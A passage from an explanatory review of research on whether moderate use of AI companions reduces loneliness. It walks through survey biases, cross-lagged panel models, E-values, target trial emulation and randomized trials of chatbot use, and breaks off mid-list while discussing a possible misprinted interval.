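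Over-adjustment can make AI appear to reduce loneliness when it has no effect. Suppose outgoing people score 40 for loneliness and reserved people score 50, however they spend their time. Without AI, outgoing people see friends for ten hours a week and reserved people for five. Using AI takes up five of those hours, so outgoing users see friends for five hours and reserved users for none. Among people who see friends for five hours a week, the users are therefore all outgoing and the non-users are all reserved. Comparing these two groups makes AI appear to reduce loneliness by 10 points.

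Something like this could have affected the Guangzhou survey. Adjusting for the size of people's human networks increased the users' advantage from 0.95 to 1.24 points. A third of users had limited networks, compared with 17% of non-users. If the users had fewer contacts before they started using AI, the adjustment corrects an unfair comparison. If using AI caused some of them to lose contact with people, the adjustment makes AI look better than it is.

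### How bias can hide a benefit

The same processes can make a helpful technology look useless or harmful. Suppose 100 people take up AI companionship in moderation. Without AI, 80 of them are lonely and would score 65 on a loneliness scale, while the other 20 are settled and would score 40, for an average of 60. If AI lowers each person's score by 5 points, they average 55. People who have never used AI average 46, so a survey finds that moderate users are 9 points lonelier. The survey doesn't reveal the 5-point benefit because the moderate users would have been 14 points lonelier than never-users without AI. AI could therefore be helping users even when surveys find more distress among them than among non-users.

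People can also leave the user group because AI helped them. Suppose AI helps half of those 80 lonely users so much that their scores fall to 45 and they stop using it, and does nothing for the other half. A later survey would count the 40 who recovered as non-users. The 40 who stayed would still score 65, and with the 20 settled users they would bring the moderate group's average to 56.7. The survey would show AI users to be lonelier than everyone else, even though AI had relieved the loneliness of 40 people.

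## Getting more from observational data

Repeated surveys of the same people can show whether loneliness or AI use came first. Several research teams have run such surveys on chatbot use. Most found small harms or no clear change, and none compared moderate users of AI companions with people who had never tried one.

### Four surveys in a year

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* is the most useful of these studies for the left arm of the J, because most of its participants were non-users at any given time. Folk and Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia up to four times, four months apart (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). Each time, they asked how often participants had used chatbots for social purposes, which included companionship, regular conversation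 and advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had used them this way in the previous four months.

People who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey tended to report more social chatbot use at the next, and increases in use were followed by more isolation four months later. Folk told 404 Media, in *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, that use had a "small" effect on isolation and that isolation had an effect of about the same size on use.

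The result depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. When they used a broader scale of social connection, less connected people later used chatbots more, but more use didn't significantly predict lower connection. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that social connection is closer to a stable self-image, which a few months of chatting would hardly change. Chance is another possible explanation, because the harm appeared on only one of two measures, which was a single question, and Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory.

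A breakup could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot, so the researchers also asked about major life events. Breakups preceded lower social connection but not more chatbot use, so they are a poor explanation for the link. Illness, job loss or a friend moving away could still have affected both. For this reason, Folk cautioned against calling the pattern a "spiral". The data were also incomplete, since about a third of participants completed only one or two of the four surveys.

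More use went with more isolation in these results, which at face value counts against a left arm. But an average over all increases in use combines people who started using AI with people who went from weekly to daily chats, so a larger harm from heavier use could hide a small benefit from starting.

### A year with Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues surveyed their Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. They estimated how use at the first survey related to wellbeing at the second, and split the relationship into two paths:

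- **Through later use.** Each SD of intensity at the start went with 0.42 SD more intensity a year later. Each SD of intensity at follow-up went with 0.08 SD lower wellbeing at follow-up (95% interval −0.14 to −0.01). Multiplying the two gives −0.03 SD.
- **Direct.** Among people with the same intensity at follow-up, each SD of intensity at the start went with a further −0.03 SD of wellbeing (−0.13 to 0.06), which is compatible with no link.

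The results for companionship use and for confiding in chatbots were similar. The paper's subtitle is *Sustained AI Companionship Predicts Lower Well-Being Through Lower Human Interaction*, but the path through later use depends on use and wellbeing measured in the same questionnaire. Suppose someone's marriage ended ten months after the first survey, and by the second survey they were miserable and talking to a chatbot every night. The researchers adjusted for wellbeing at the first survey, but that was before the marriage ended, so this case would still add to the link between heavy use and lower wellbeing even if the chatbot had done no harm.

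The weak direct path doesn't show that AI is harmless either, because it compares people who used Character.AI differently a year ago but use it equally now. If a chatbot affects mood only while people are using it, that comparison would miss the effect. Adding the two paths gives a better estimate of how earlier use relates to later wellbeing, about −0.06 SD for each SD of intensity. This total could still reflect lasting differences between heavier and lighter users, though not a crisis that began after the first survey.

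The researchers tested whether the timing of their measurements mattered by simulating each person's use at points between the surveys. They mixed the two measured values in different proportions and added random noise. The link with wellbeing stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to the first survey. Because the simulated values came from the same two measurements, they added no information about what people did in the months between.

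The 108 people who had stopped using the chatbots are this study's closest equivalent to non-users, and the researchers counted their later use as zero. The link between intensity and wellbeing at follow-up was −0.08 with them included and −0.12 among the 331 who continued. Including the quitters extends the range of use, so it should have strengthened the link if their wellbeing had followed the trend among continuing users. The weaker link suggests that their wellbeing was lower than that trend predicts. This is a faint left arm of the J made up entirely of former users, although the difference between the two estimates could easily be chance.

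Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, but the second average covers only the 439 people who returned. Happier people were less likely to return, so the average could have fallen even if nobody's satisfaction had changed.

### Six months with ChatGPT in Japan

*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months and distinguished uses such as conversation, seeking advice, translation and programming. At a single point in time, people who asked ChatGPT more questions or sought more advice from it tended to be lonelier, and loneliness was in turn linked to lower wellbeing. Over the six months, the researchers found no such indirect link between use and wellbeing.

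They suggest that the effects may be short-lived. Another possibility is that the loneliness came first, and lonely people ask chatbots for more advice. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, a review of research on dependence on conversational AI, points out that a mediation analysis of data collected at a single point in time can't establish that the supposed intermediate step came first.

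Programming was the only use of ChatGPT linked to declining wellbeing, and loneliness played no part. Help with code is unlikely to cause unhappiness, so the explanation may be pressure at work, or chance, since the researchers tested many uses. If the same link had appeared for conversation, many readers would probably have taken it as evidence that AI companionship is harmful.

### Differences between people and changes within them

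Psychologists often analyse repeated surveys with a cross-lagged panel model, which uses each measure to predict the other at the next survey:

loneliness now = a × loneliness before + b × AI use before + error

AI use now = c × AI use before + d × loneliness before + error

The coefficients b and d are the cross-lagged effects. If b is positive, people who used AI more at one survey were lonelier at the next than others who had started out equally lonely. Either an effect of AI or lasting differences between people can produce this pattern, though researchers often interpret it as an effect of AI.

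Suppose two women both score 20 for loneliness in January. One usually scores 24 and chats with an AI every night, but January was a good month for her. The other usually scores 16 and never uses AI, but January was a bad month for her. By May both are back to their usual scores. Because their January scores were equal, the model links AI use to an 8-point difference in May, although neither woman's usual loneliness has changed.

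Even a weak lasting relationship can have this effect. Suppose half the variation in loneliness and in AI use comes from lasting differences between people, and the other half from temporary ups and downs. Suppose also that people's usual levels of loneliness and AI use correlate at 0.2, and that neither affects the other. A single survey would then find a correlation of 0.1, about what Liu and colleagues found between session length and loneliness. The cross-lagged model would estimate both b and d at 0.05. In a sample of 2,000 people, both would probably be statistically significant, and a researcher might report that loneliness and AI use reinforce each other.

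Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015) described this problem in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* reports significant "causal effects" in 98% of randomly chosen pairs of variables from a large longitudinal study, all with correlations between 0.20 and 0.70. Lucas (2023), in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, used simulated data to show that under realistic assumptions the model very often finds effects that don't exist, and sometimes underestimates real ones.

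A common remedy is to add random intercepts, which represent each person's usual level of loneliness and of AI use. The model then tests whether people who use AI more than they usually do become lonelier than usual. *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models* explains that this adjusts for all stable differences between people, even unmeasured ones, provided their influence stays constant. *Re-examining the pain–depression vicious cycle in knee osteoarthritis* states that the model requires at least three surveys. It can therefore be used with Folk and Dunn's four surveys but not with the two Character.AI surveys.

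Separating lasting differences between people from changes within each person can change a study's conclusion. *Beyond access* examined older Chinese adults' use of technology. Those who persistently used it for a narrower range of purposes also had persistently more depressive symptoms (a correlation of 0.56). But a change in a person's range of uses didn't predict a later change in that person's symptoms (−0.01, interval −0.11 to 0.10).

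*A comparison of different approaches for estimating cross-lagged effects* (2022) notes, however, that random intercepts rely on assumptions about the form of the model and adjust only for confounding that is constant over time. *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* disputes Lucas's case for preferring them. A particular drawback for the J-curve is that the model estimates effects only from people whose use changes, whereas the left arm of the J compares steady moderate users with steady non-users. If someone chats for twenty minutes a day throughout a study, the model treats both the steady use and any steady benefit as part of that person's usual level.

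The time between surveys also matters. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* (2026) surveyed 753 Finnish adults six times. At surveys when people's internet use was more problematic than usual, they were also lonelier than usual. But neither predicted the other at surveys six or twelve months later. If a chatbot relieved loneliness for only a week, a survey six months later would likewise not detect the effect.

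The most favourable of these studies for AI shows why the choice of model matters. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, Hu (2026) surveyed 1,200 Chinese chatbot users three times, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt one standard deviation more supported by chatbots at the second survey scored on average 0.92 points lower for loneliness at the third, on a scale from 8 to 32. The same link between the first and second surveys was much weaker and not statistically significant. In both intervals, students who felt more supported also became more anxious about social interaction.

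Hu used an ordinary cross-lagged model because the version with random intercepts didn't reach a stable solution, so lasting differences between students could explain the results. The exposure was how supported students felt, not how much they used AI, and students who readily feel supported may be less lonely regardless of AI use. The depression data are also puzzling, because the reported share of students above the threshold for moderate depression rose from 55.0% to 72.9% between the second and third surveys, while average scores barely changed (12.39 and 12.45, with similar spreads).

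In Hu's study, only students with strong support from other people were less lonely after feeling supported by AI. For those with little human support, the link was close to zero. This goes against Dunn's suggestion that chatbots may be most worthwhile for people who badly lack company.

### Separating never-users from former users

Suppose a survey finds that moderate users of AI companions average 17 on a loneliness scale and non-users average 19. An analyst can test this 2-point gap in several ways, starting by checking who the non-users are.

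The survey should ask non-users whether they have ever used AI for company, how much they used it and why they stopped. Suppose 20% of non-users are former users, who average 21, and the rest are never-users, who average 18.5. The gap between moderate users and never-users is then 1.5 points, so former users accounted for a quarter of the original gap.

But any harm AI did to former users is then missing from both groups. Analysts can run a second analysis that counts former users at their previous level of use, as Srivatsa and colleagues did for drinkers. However, loneliness measured years after someone quit may have little to do with AI.

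Neither version makes never-users similar to users. A few former users will still be counted as never-users because they have forgotten trying a chatbot or won't admit to it.

### Comparing people who tried AI once with regular light users

If regular use reduces loneliness, people who use an AI companion every week should benefit more than people who tried one once or twice. In studies of alcohol, people who drank only rarely appeared to benefit at least as much as regular light drinkers, which is evidence against the idea that light drinking caused the benefit.

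Suppose never-users average 18.5, people who tried AI once or twice average 17.1, and regular light users average 17.0. Almost all of the gap is then between people who never tried AI and people who barely tried it. The most likely explanation is that people who try new things differ from those who don't. If the people who barely tried AI averaged 18.4 instead, the pattern would fit a benefit from regular light use much better.

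This comparison needs about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD. The survey by Perlis and colleagues has enough people who used AI once or twice, and almost enough who used it monthly or weekly, but it measured AI use of all kinds rather than companionship.

A good result still wouldn't prove that regular use helps. People who tried a chatbot and disliked it end up in the "once or twice" group, while those who got on well with it become regular users, so the regular users could look better off simply because people with bad experiences had left. A bad result isn't conclusive either, since a single conversation could have a lasting benefit, for example by persuading someone to ring an old friend.

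### Looking for effects where AI can't have any

Loneliness before a person started using AI companions is a good negative control outcome, because their AI use can't have affected it. Some long-running surveys measured people's loneliness in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when few people had an AI companion. If today's moderate users were already less lonely than today's never-users, AI didn't cause that earlier difference.

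Suppose the gap was 1.2 points in 2021 and is 1.5 points now. Then at most 0.3 points of it appeared after AI companionship became common. Even those 0.3 points are an effect of AI only if the gap would otherwise have stayed at 1.2, and it might have widened anyway as the two groups grew older. The 2021 scores must also come from a survey done at the time, because people who are lonely now may remember their past as lonelier than it was.

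Analysts can also use a negative control exposure, meaning a use of AI unrelated to companionship, such as translation or spreadsheets. If people who use AI moderately for these tasks are less lonely than non-users, and by the same amount as people who use it for companionship, the explanation is probably the kind of person who uses AI. The programming result from Japan is a similar warning, although there the bias would make AI look harmful.

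Perlis and colleagues found more depressive symptoms with personal use of AI but not with use for work or school. The lack of a link with work or school use doesn't rule out a general tendency for AI users to be more depressed, which could also explain the link with personal use. Using AI for work generally requires a job, and people with jobs tend to be less depressed, so employment could have masked that tendency.

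Negative controls detect only the biases that they share with the main comparison. Loneliness in 2021 can reveal a lasting difference in sociability, but not a bereavement last month that led someone to start using a chatbot. To detect the effect of such events, the analyst needs to know what was happening in people's lives just before they started.

### Imitating a trial with new users

In target trial emulation, researchers write down the randomized trial they would like to run, then imitate each part of it with observational data. For the left arm of the J, the plan might look like this.

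| Part of the trial | Ideal trial | Imitation using repeated surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Adults who have never used AI for company | The same, identified before anyone starts |
| Comparison | Start at about 15 minutes a day, or don't start | People who start at about that level, and people who don't |
| Assignment | Random | Adjust for loneliness, health, income and friendships just before the start |
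| Start of follow-up | The day of assignment | The day of starting, with matching dates for people who don't start |
| Outcome | Loneliness six months later | The same |
| People who give up | Stay in their assigned group | Stay in the group they began in |

The most important change from an ordinary survey is to study new users. Suppose 100 people who would otherwise score 60 on a 100-point loneliness scale begin using an AI companion. It makes 30 of them lonelier, raising their scores to 66, and they quit within a month. The other 70 are unaffected. An analysis of new users includes everyone who started and finds an average of 61.8, a harm of 1.8 points. A survey of people who have used the app for at least a month finds an average of 60 and no harm. Zhang and colleagues required more than a month of use, so their data can't be used to emulate a trial of starting use, though they could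 be used to emulate a trial of cutting down.

Researchers also need to measure confounders before AI use starts and outcomes afterwards. Suppose a panel is surveyed in January, May and September, and someone first reports using an AI companion in May. They could have started at any time since January, so loneliness reported in May could be a reason for starting or a result of it. The analyst should therefore adjust for January's loneliness score and use September's as the outcome. But if the person started because of a bereavement in March, the January score won't reflect its effect. Shorter gaps between surveys, or dated usage logs, would reduce this problem.

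It is also hard to decide who counts as a moderate user. If the analyst includes only people who stayed at 15 minutes a day for six months, this excludes anyone who quit or went on to heavy use, and those who remain may be the ones AI suited. The emulation in the table avoids this by grouping people according to how they began. To estimate the effect of staying moderate, the analyst can follow people until they depart from the moderate dose, then give extra weight to similar people who kept to it. This works only if the survey has measured why people departed. Many people will depart from their starting dose. In the Character.AI study, intensity and background at the first survey accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in intensity a year later.

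The emulated trial that found no significant link between frequent AI use and depression covered AI use in general. No similar study has compared starting moderate AI companionship with not starting. Even a careful emulation would only partly measure people's reasons for starting. Two people with the same loneliness score, income and number of friends may differ in how hard they are trying to change their lives, and the one trying harder may be more likely both to download a companion app and to join a choir.

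### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

An E-value shows how strongly an unmeasured confounder would have to be linked to both the exposure and the outcome to explain away an association. For a relative risk (RR) above 1, the formula is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a relative risk below 1, the analyst first divides 1 by it. Low-volume drinkers had a relative risk of death of 0.86 in Stockwell and colleagues' uncorrected data, and 1 ÷ 0.86 is 1.163. The E-value is therefore

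1.163 + √(1.163 × 0.163) = 1.163 + 0.435 = 1.60.

An unmeasured factor such as frailty could explain the whole apparent benefit if it were 1.6 times as common in abstainers as in light drinkers and made death 1.6 times as likely. If one of those links were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. This threshold of 1.6, called the E-value, falls to 1.46 at the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect (0.90).

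For AI, Perlis and colleagues found that daily users had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression, compared with everyone else. When an outcome is common, an odds ratio is further from 1 than the relative risk, so analysts often take its square root as an approximation. The square root of 1.29 is 1.136, which gives

1.136 + √(1.136 × 0.136) = 1.136 + 0.393 = 1.53.

The square root of the odds ratio approximates the relative risk most accurately when about half of people have the outcome. Here 25.9% of the comparison group did, and using that figure to convert the odds ratio directly gives a relative risk of about 1.20 and an E-value of 1.69.

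Both values are low enough for an ordinary difference between people to matter. Suppose 30% of daily users were already lonely before they took up AI, compared with 20% of everyone else, and lonely people are three times as likely to be depressed. Depression would then be (0.7 + 0.3 × 3) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 3) = 1.14 times as common in daily users, even if AI had no effect. That would account for the entire relative risk of 1.136. Perlis and colleagues didn't adjust for earlier loneliness.

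This odds ratio doesn't describe either arm of the J. For a left arm of 0.1 SD, a standard conversion gives a relative risk of about 1.10 and an E-value of about 1.42, so a fairly weak hidden factor could produce the whole left arm.

The E-value is a minimum, and a confounder that exceeds it may still be too weak to explain an association if it is rare. In the American heart study that Srivatsa and colleagues used, 14% of lifetime abstainers had diabetes, compared with 6% of moderate drinkers, a ratio of 2.3. If diabetes doubled the risk of death, both that ratio and the doubled risk would be well above the E-value of 1.60. But diabetes would make abstainers only 1.14 ÷ 1.06 = 1.08 times as likely to die, about half the increase needed to explain a relative risk of 1.163. Several such factors together could explain it.

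E-values also apply only to confounding. Even with a high E-value, lonely people may have increased their AI use, unhappy users may have quit before the survey, or heavy users may have described themselves as non-users.

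## Trials that assign people to AI companions

Random assignment accounts for hidden factors like these, including ones nobody has thought of. Several research teams have randomly assigned people to chat with an AI or do something else. In these trials, one conversation with an AI companion relieved loneliness for a while. But daily conversations over two to four weeks didn't leave people less lonely than a comparison group, and in the largest trial they left people lonelier.

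The researchers asked participants to use the companions briefly, mostly for five to fifteen minutes a day, and none of the trials assigned anyone to heavy use. The results are therefore evidence about the left arm of the J.

### Relief after one conversation

The best evidence for a benefit comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), a working paper later published in the Journal of Consumer Research (2026). The researchers built a caring, friendly chatbot called Jessie on GPT-3, an early large language model. According to a business school's summary by Sasin, also titled *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Jessie paused before replying, showed that it was typing and remembered the last 40 messages.

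People who chatted with an AI companion became less lonely than people who watched YouTube videos, wrote in a journal, used a task-based AI assistant or did nothing. A later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), reports that the relief was about as large as that from talking to a human stranger.

The researchers also varied the chatbot's instructions in 15-minute conversations, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. A chatbot told to be useless didn't change loneliness, so just typing to a machine doesn't explain the effect. One told to be helpful but not empathetic had a small effect, and one that was helpful, empathetic, friendly and upbeat had the largest. The researchers think the main reason is that people felt heard.

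Participants expected little benefit, so high expectations don't explain the result either. But people who rate their loneliness before and after fifteen minutes with a kind chatbot can guess which answer the researchers hope for, and may give it. The comparison with the useless chatbot doesn't rule this out, because people will guess differently after a useless conversation.

In another of the studies, participants talked with the chatbot for 15 minutes every day for a week. The relief recurred, but De Freitas notes that it didn't accumulate from one session to the next. Suppose a woman scores 50 for loneliness before each chat and 45 afterwards. After seven days of this, she still starts the eighth at 50. Surveys that look for a J mostly ask people how lonely they are in general, which is closer to the 50 than to the 45. Moderate use would have to lower the score before each chat to produce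 the left arm of the J.

### Two and three weeks of daily chatting

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot*, tested whether loneliness falls over a longer period. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting another first-semester student picked at random, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing a one-sentence journal entry. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the conversations took place on the messaging platform Discord, and the students filled in a loneliness scale before the study and on day 15.

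Only the students who texted a peer became less lonely. Their loneliness scores fell by about 9%, 404 Media reports. They also felt less isolated than the students who kept a journal, according to Petrova's *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (2026). The chatbot eased negative mood but reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day did, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

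In the 15-minute experiments, a companion had matched a human stranger. Both results could be right, because strangers who text every day for two weeks get to know each other. Two new students may end up having lunch together or meeting each other's friends, whereas a chatbot can offer only more conversation.

De Freitas raises two objections to the trial. The paired students had met briefly face to face beforehand, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. The meeting may have helped the peer group, but it can't explain why the chatbot did no better than the journal, whereas a lack of memory between sessions might.

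Sample size is a more serious limitation. With about 99 students in each group, a simple comparison between groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 SD. If the analysis adjusts for students' starting scores, and those correlate at 0.8 with their final scores, the detectable difference falls to about 0.24 SD. The trial is therefore evidence against a large benefit from the chatbot, but it could easily have missed a benefit of 0.1 SD.

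*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) has the same limitation. The researchers assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing text-based word games. Participants completed a 20-item loneliness scale and an 18-item social health scale four times. Replika had no significant overall effect on either measure or on relationships with other people. The researchers monitored whether people did their daily task, so low compliance probably doesn't explain the lack of effect. But a simple comparison of two groups of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 SD or more.

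Guingrich and Graziano also looked for effects on particular people. Participants with a stronger desire for company tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had a greater impact on their dealings with family and friends. The impact score measured distance from "neutral" in either direction, so people who felt greatly helped or greatly harmed would both score high. The researchers also didn't randomize how humanlike Replika seemed, and people who readily see a mind in a chatbot may also readily report that it affected them.

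### A month of personal conversations in France

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports the largest trial. The researchers asked half of a sample of French adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with any generative AI tool they liked. The other half carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the sample size as 12,365 people.

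The people asked to chat became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group. They also reported more depressive feelings and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov reports that they still rated their AI conversations as more pleasant than the control group did, so a pleasant conversation is poor evidence that the habit is good for someone. The result is also consistent with *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which ChatGPT users were asked to give up AI assistants for two weeks.

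This trial comes closest to testing the left arm of the J, because the dose was moderate, the comparison was ordinary life, and the sample was large enough to detect small effects. In the analysis plan for *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) expected 8,000 people to finish and calculated that they could reliably detect a difference of 0.06 SD. With that many people, a difference of about 0.04 SD would be statistically significant, so the harm could be real but too small for most individuals to notice.

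The main analysis, called intention to treat, compares everyone asked to chat with everyone not asked, whether or not they complied. This keeps the groups comparable but dilutes the effect of chatting. Suppose 70% of the treatment group and 20% of the control group talked to an AI regularly about personal matters. The request then changed the behaviour of half the treatment group. If the treatment group ended up 0.05 SD lonelier than the control group on average, and the request had no other effect, the people who changed their behaviour became 0.10 SD lonelier on average.

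But the researchers told people to discuss their experiences, feelings, goals and concerns, and thinking about worries every day for a month could worsen people's mood with or without an AI. The control group had no equivalent task, although the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), shows that its members kept a private note of the days when they had personal conversations with AI. A third group asked to write about their concerns each day would have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of dwelling on problems.

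Before the trial, Fréget and colleagues set out rival predictions. Conversations with AI might help people work through their concerns or encourage them to brood, and might support human relationships or replace them. The results fit brooding and replacement better. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some chats keep people dwelling on their resentments and worries, which makes them a little less likely to see friends or family. The researchers never saw the conversations, so they can't check whether this happened.

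The trial also leaves some uncertainty about people who have never used AI for company. The sample included both new and existing users, and the planned subgroups cover loneliness, remote work, gender, age and relationship status but not earlier AI use. When Kirk and colleagues surveyed British adults in 2025, two-thirds had not used AI for company or support in the past year. If France is similar, many people in the treatment group were new users, but the result is still an average across new and existing users.

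Some people who would choose AI companionship might benefit from it even though the average person asked to try it doesn't. The French result therefore may not apply to every enthusiastic user. This is less of a problem when advising non-users, since they haven't chosen AI companionship.

### Assigned conditions and chosen minutes

In a randomized trial, only what the researchers assign is random. Anything participants choose afterwards is open to the same confounding and reverse causation as in a survey. This matters most for a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which people often cite as experimental evidence that heavy chatbot use makes people lonely.

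Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants decided how long to talk.

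The revised version of the paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Only the first result comes from random assignment, while the second is a correlation. The people who talked longest may have been those having a bad month.

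Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. It may also have missed small differences between the three modes. Each mode had about 327 people, and a simple comparison between two groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 SD or more.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, gave a different account of voice. It reported that voice chatbots at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage shrank at high levels of use, especially with the neutral voice. The researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text but not to light or heavy use, so this J-like pattern doesn't show that heavy use reduces the benefit of voice.

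This pattern can appear even if voice has no effect on anyone. Suppose each group contains 40 lonely people who score 60 and 60 others who score 40, and nobody's score changes. If voice appeals more to lonely people, more of them will become heavy users.

| Group | Light users | Heavy users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 30 lonely, 45 others: average 48.0 | 10 lonely, 15 others: average 48.0 | 48.0 |
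| Voice | 20 lonely, 50 others: average 45.7 | 20 lonely, 10 others: average 53.3 | 48.0 |

People with the voice chatbot are 2.3 points less lonely than people with the text chatbot among light users, but 5.3 points lonelier among heavy users. These comparisons divide people by how much they used the chatbot, which undoes the random assignment. The only randomized comparison is in the final column, and it shows no difference.

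Adjusting for loneliness at the start would fix the problem in this example, because nobody's loneliness changes during the month. The adjustment wouldn't help if some people's lives got worse in the second week and they then used the chatbot more, particularly if the chatbot could speak aloud.

Using voice as an instrumental variable, as genetic studies use genes that affect drinking, would not rescue the finding. This method would compare the change in minutes with the change in loneliness, assuming that voice affects loneliness only by making people talk for longer. But hearing a voice also changes what the conversation is like, so any effect on loneliness could come from the voice itself.

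### Warmth as the assigned dose

Kirk and colleagues randomized how warm the AI was, rather than how much time people spent with it. They used a "steering vector", a pattern of numbers they could add to or subtract from the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model. Adding it made the model's replies more personal, humorous and emotional, and more geared toward building a relationship, while subtracting it made them colder and more formal. The researchers set the vector's strength at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

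The research included two main trials, with 3,534 UK adults in total. In the longer one, 2,028 people signed up for a month of conversations, 1,996 had at least one and 1,820 reached the end. About 400 people talked to each of the five versions of the AI. The researchers also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss their emotional and personal lives and the other half to debate UK government policy. In a separate randomization, half got an AI that could draw on summaries of earlier conversations, and the rest got one that started afresh each time.

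The clearest effects were on how much people liked the AI. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging than the cold ones (95% interval 5.4 to 9.5) and 5.4 points more likeable (3.4 to 7.5). They didn't find the warm versions more helpful (a difference of 0.2 points, −1.9 to 2.3). Appeal was highest at the moderately warm setting of 0.5 and lower at 1.

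In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings of the warm versions gradually fell and those of the cold versions rose.

People grew more attached to the AI even as it appealed to them less. Those with a warm version agreed 6.0 points more strongly that they felt sad when the week's conversations ended, and this sadness increased over the month. They also rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher (3.2 to 8.5). Both measures were highest at moderate warmth. Meanwhile, people's sense that the AI understood them declined.

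In 23% of participants, sadness at parting from the AI grew while liking for it fell, which the researchers regard as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one. When the warm version was combined with emotional conversations and compared with a cold version and policy debates, there was one more case for every 11 people. The pattern isn't a diagnosis of addiction. The rise in sadness came mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the AI and some sadness was to be expected.

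None of this led to better or worse emotional or social health. Before and after the month, participants completed questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connectedness. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 SD for emotional health (−0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

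These intervals rule out an effect of 0.1 SD on emotional health in either direction, and a benefit of more than 0.1 SD on social health. The main comparison could still have missed a curved relationship, because it averages the moderately warm version with the very warm one. If moderate warmth helped and extreme warmth did equal harm, the average effect would be zero. The researchers also ran a comparison using only the two moderate settings, −0.5 and 0.5, and report that their results held up.

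Because wellbeing was flat, the peak in liking and attachment doesn't show that moderate warmth is healthy. People were most likely to want more of the moderately warm version, which would be good only if having more of it helped them.

Memory made no difference to health either, although people noticed whether the AI had it, rating its recall at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. This weakens the suggestion that the chatbot in the trial by Li and colleagues failed to reduce loneliness because it forgot earlier conversations.

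The topic of conversation did have a small effect. People randomly assigned to talk about their emotions and personal lives for a month ended with worse emotional health than people assigned to debate policy, by 0.06 SD (0.01 to 0.11). Both groups talked to an AI, so the emotional conversations may have done harm, or the policy debates may have done some good.

### One session and a month of sessions

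To find out which, Kirk and colleagues used their other trial, in which 1,506 people had a single session with the AI and answered the health questions again about a month later. Compared with this group, people who had emotional conversations for a month were no different in emotional health (0.01 SD, −0.04 to 0.07), while those who debated policy for a month were better off by 0.09 SD. The researchers conclude that emotional conversations may be a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm.

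A test of the left arm needs to compare almost no use with moderate use. This comparison appears to do that, but participants weren't randomly assigned to one session or a month of them. The two groups came from the same recruitment pool but signed up for different studies. People willing to commit to a conversation every weekday for four weeks may have steadier lives, and the month-long participants also had a regular paid activity. Either could improve emotional health regardless of the AI, whereas arguing with a chatbot about government policy seems unlikely to.

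The printed interval for the policy result, 0.08 to 0.25, also looks wrong. Intervals of this kind normally extend equally far on both sides of the estimate, but the midpoint of this one is 0.165, not 0.09. Two other results suggest that the estimate is right and the interval is a misprint:

- The interval for emotional conversations extends about 0.055 on each side. The groups were of similar size, so the interval for the policy result should be about 0.03 to 0.15.
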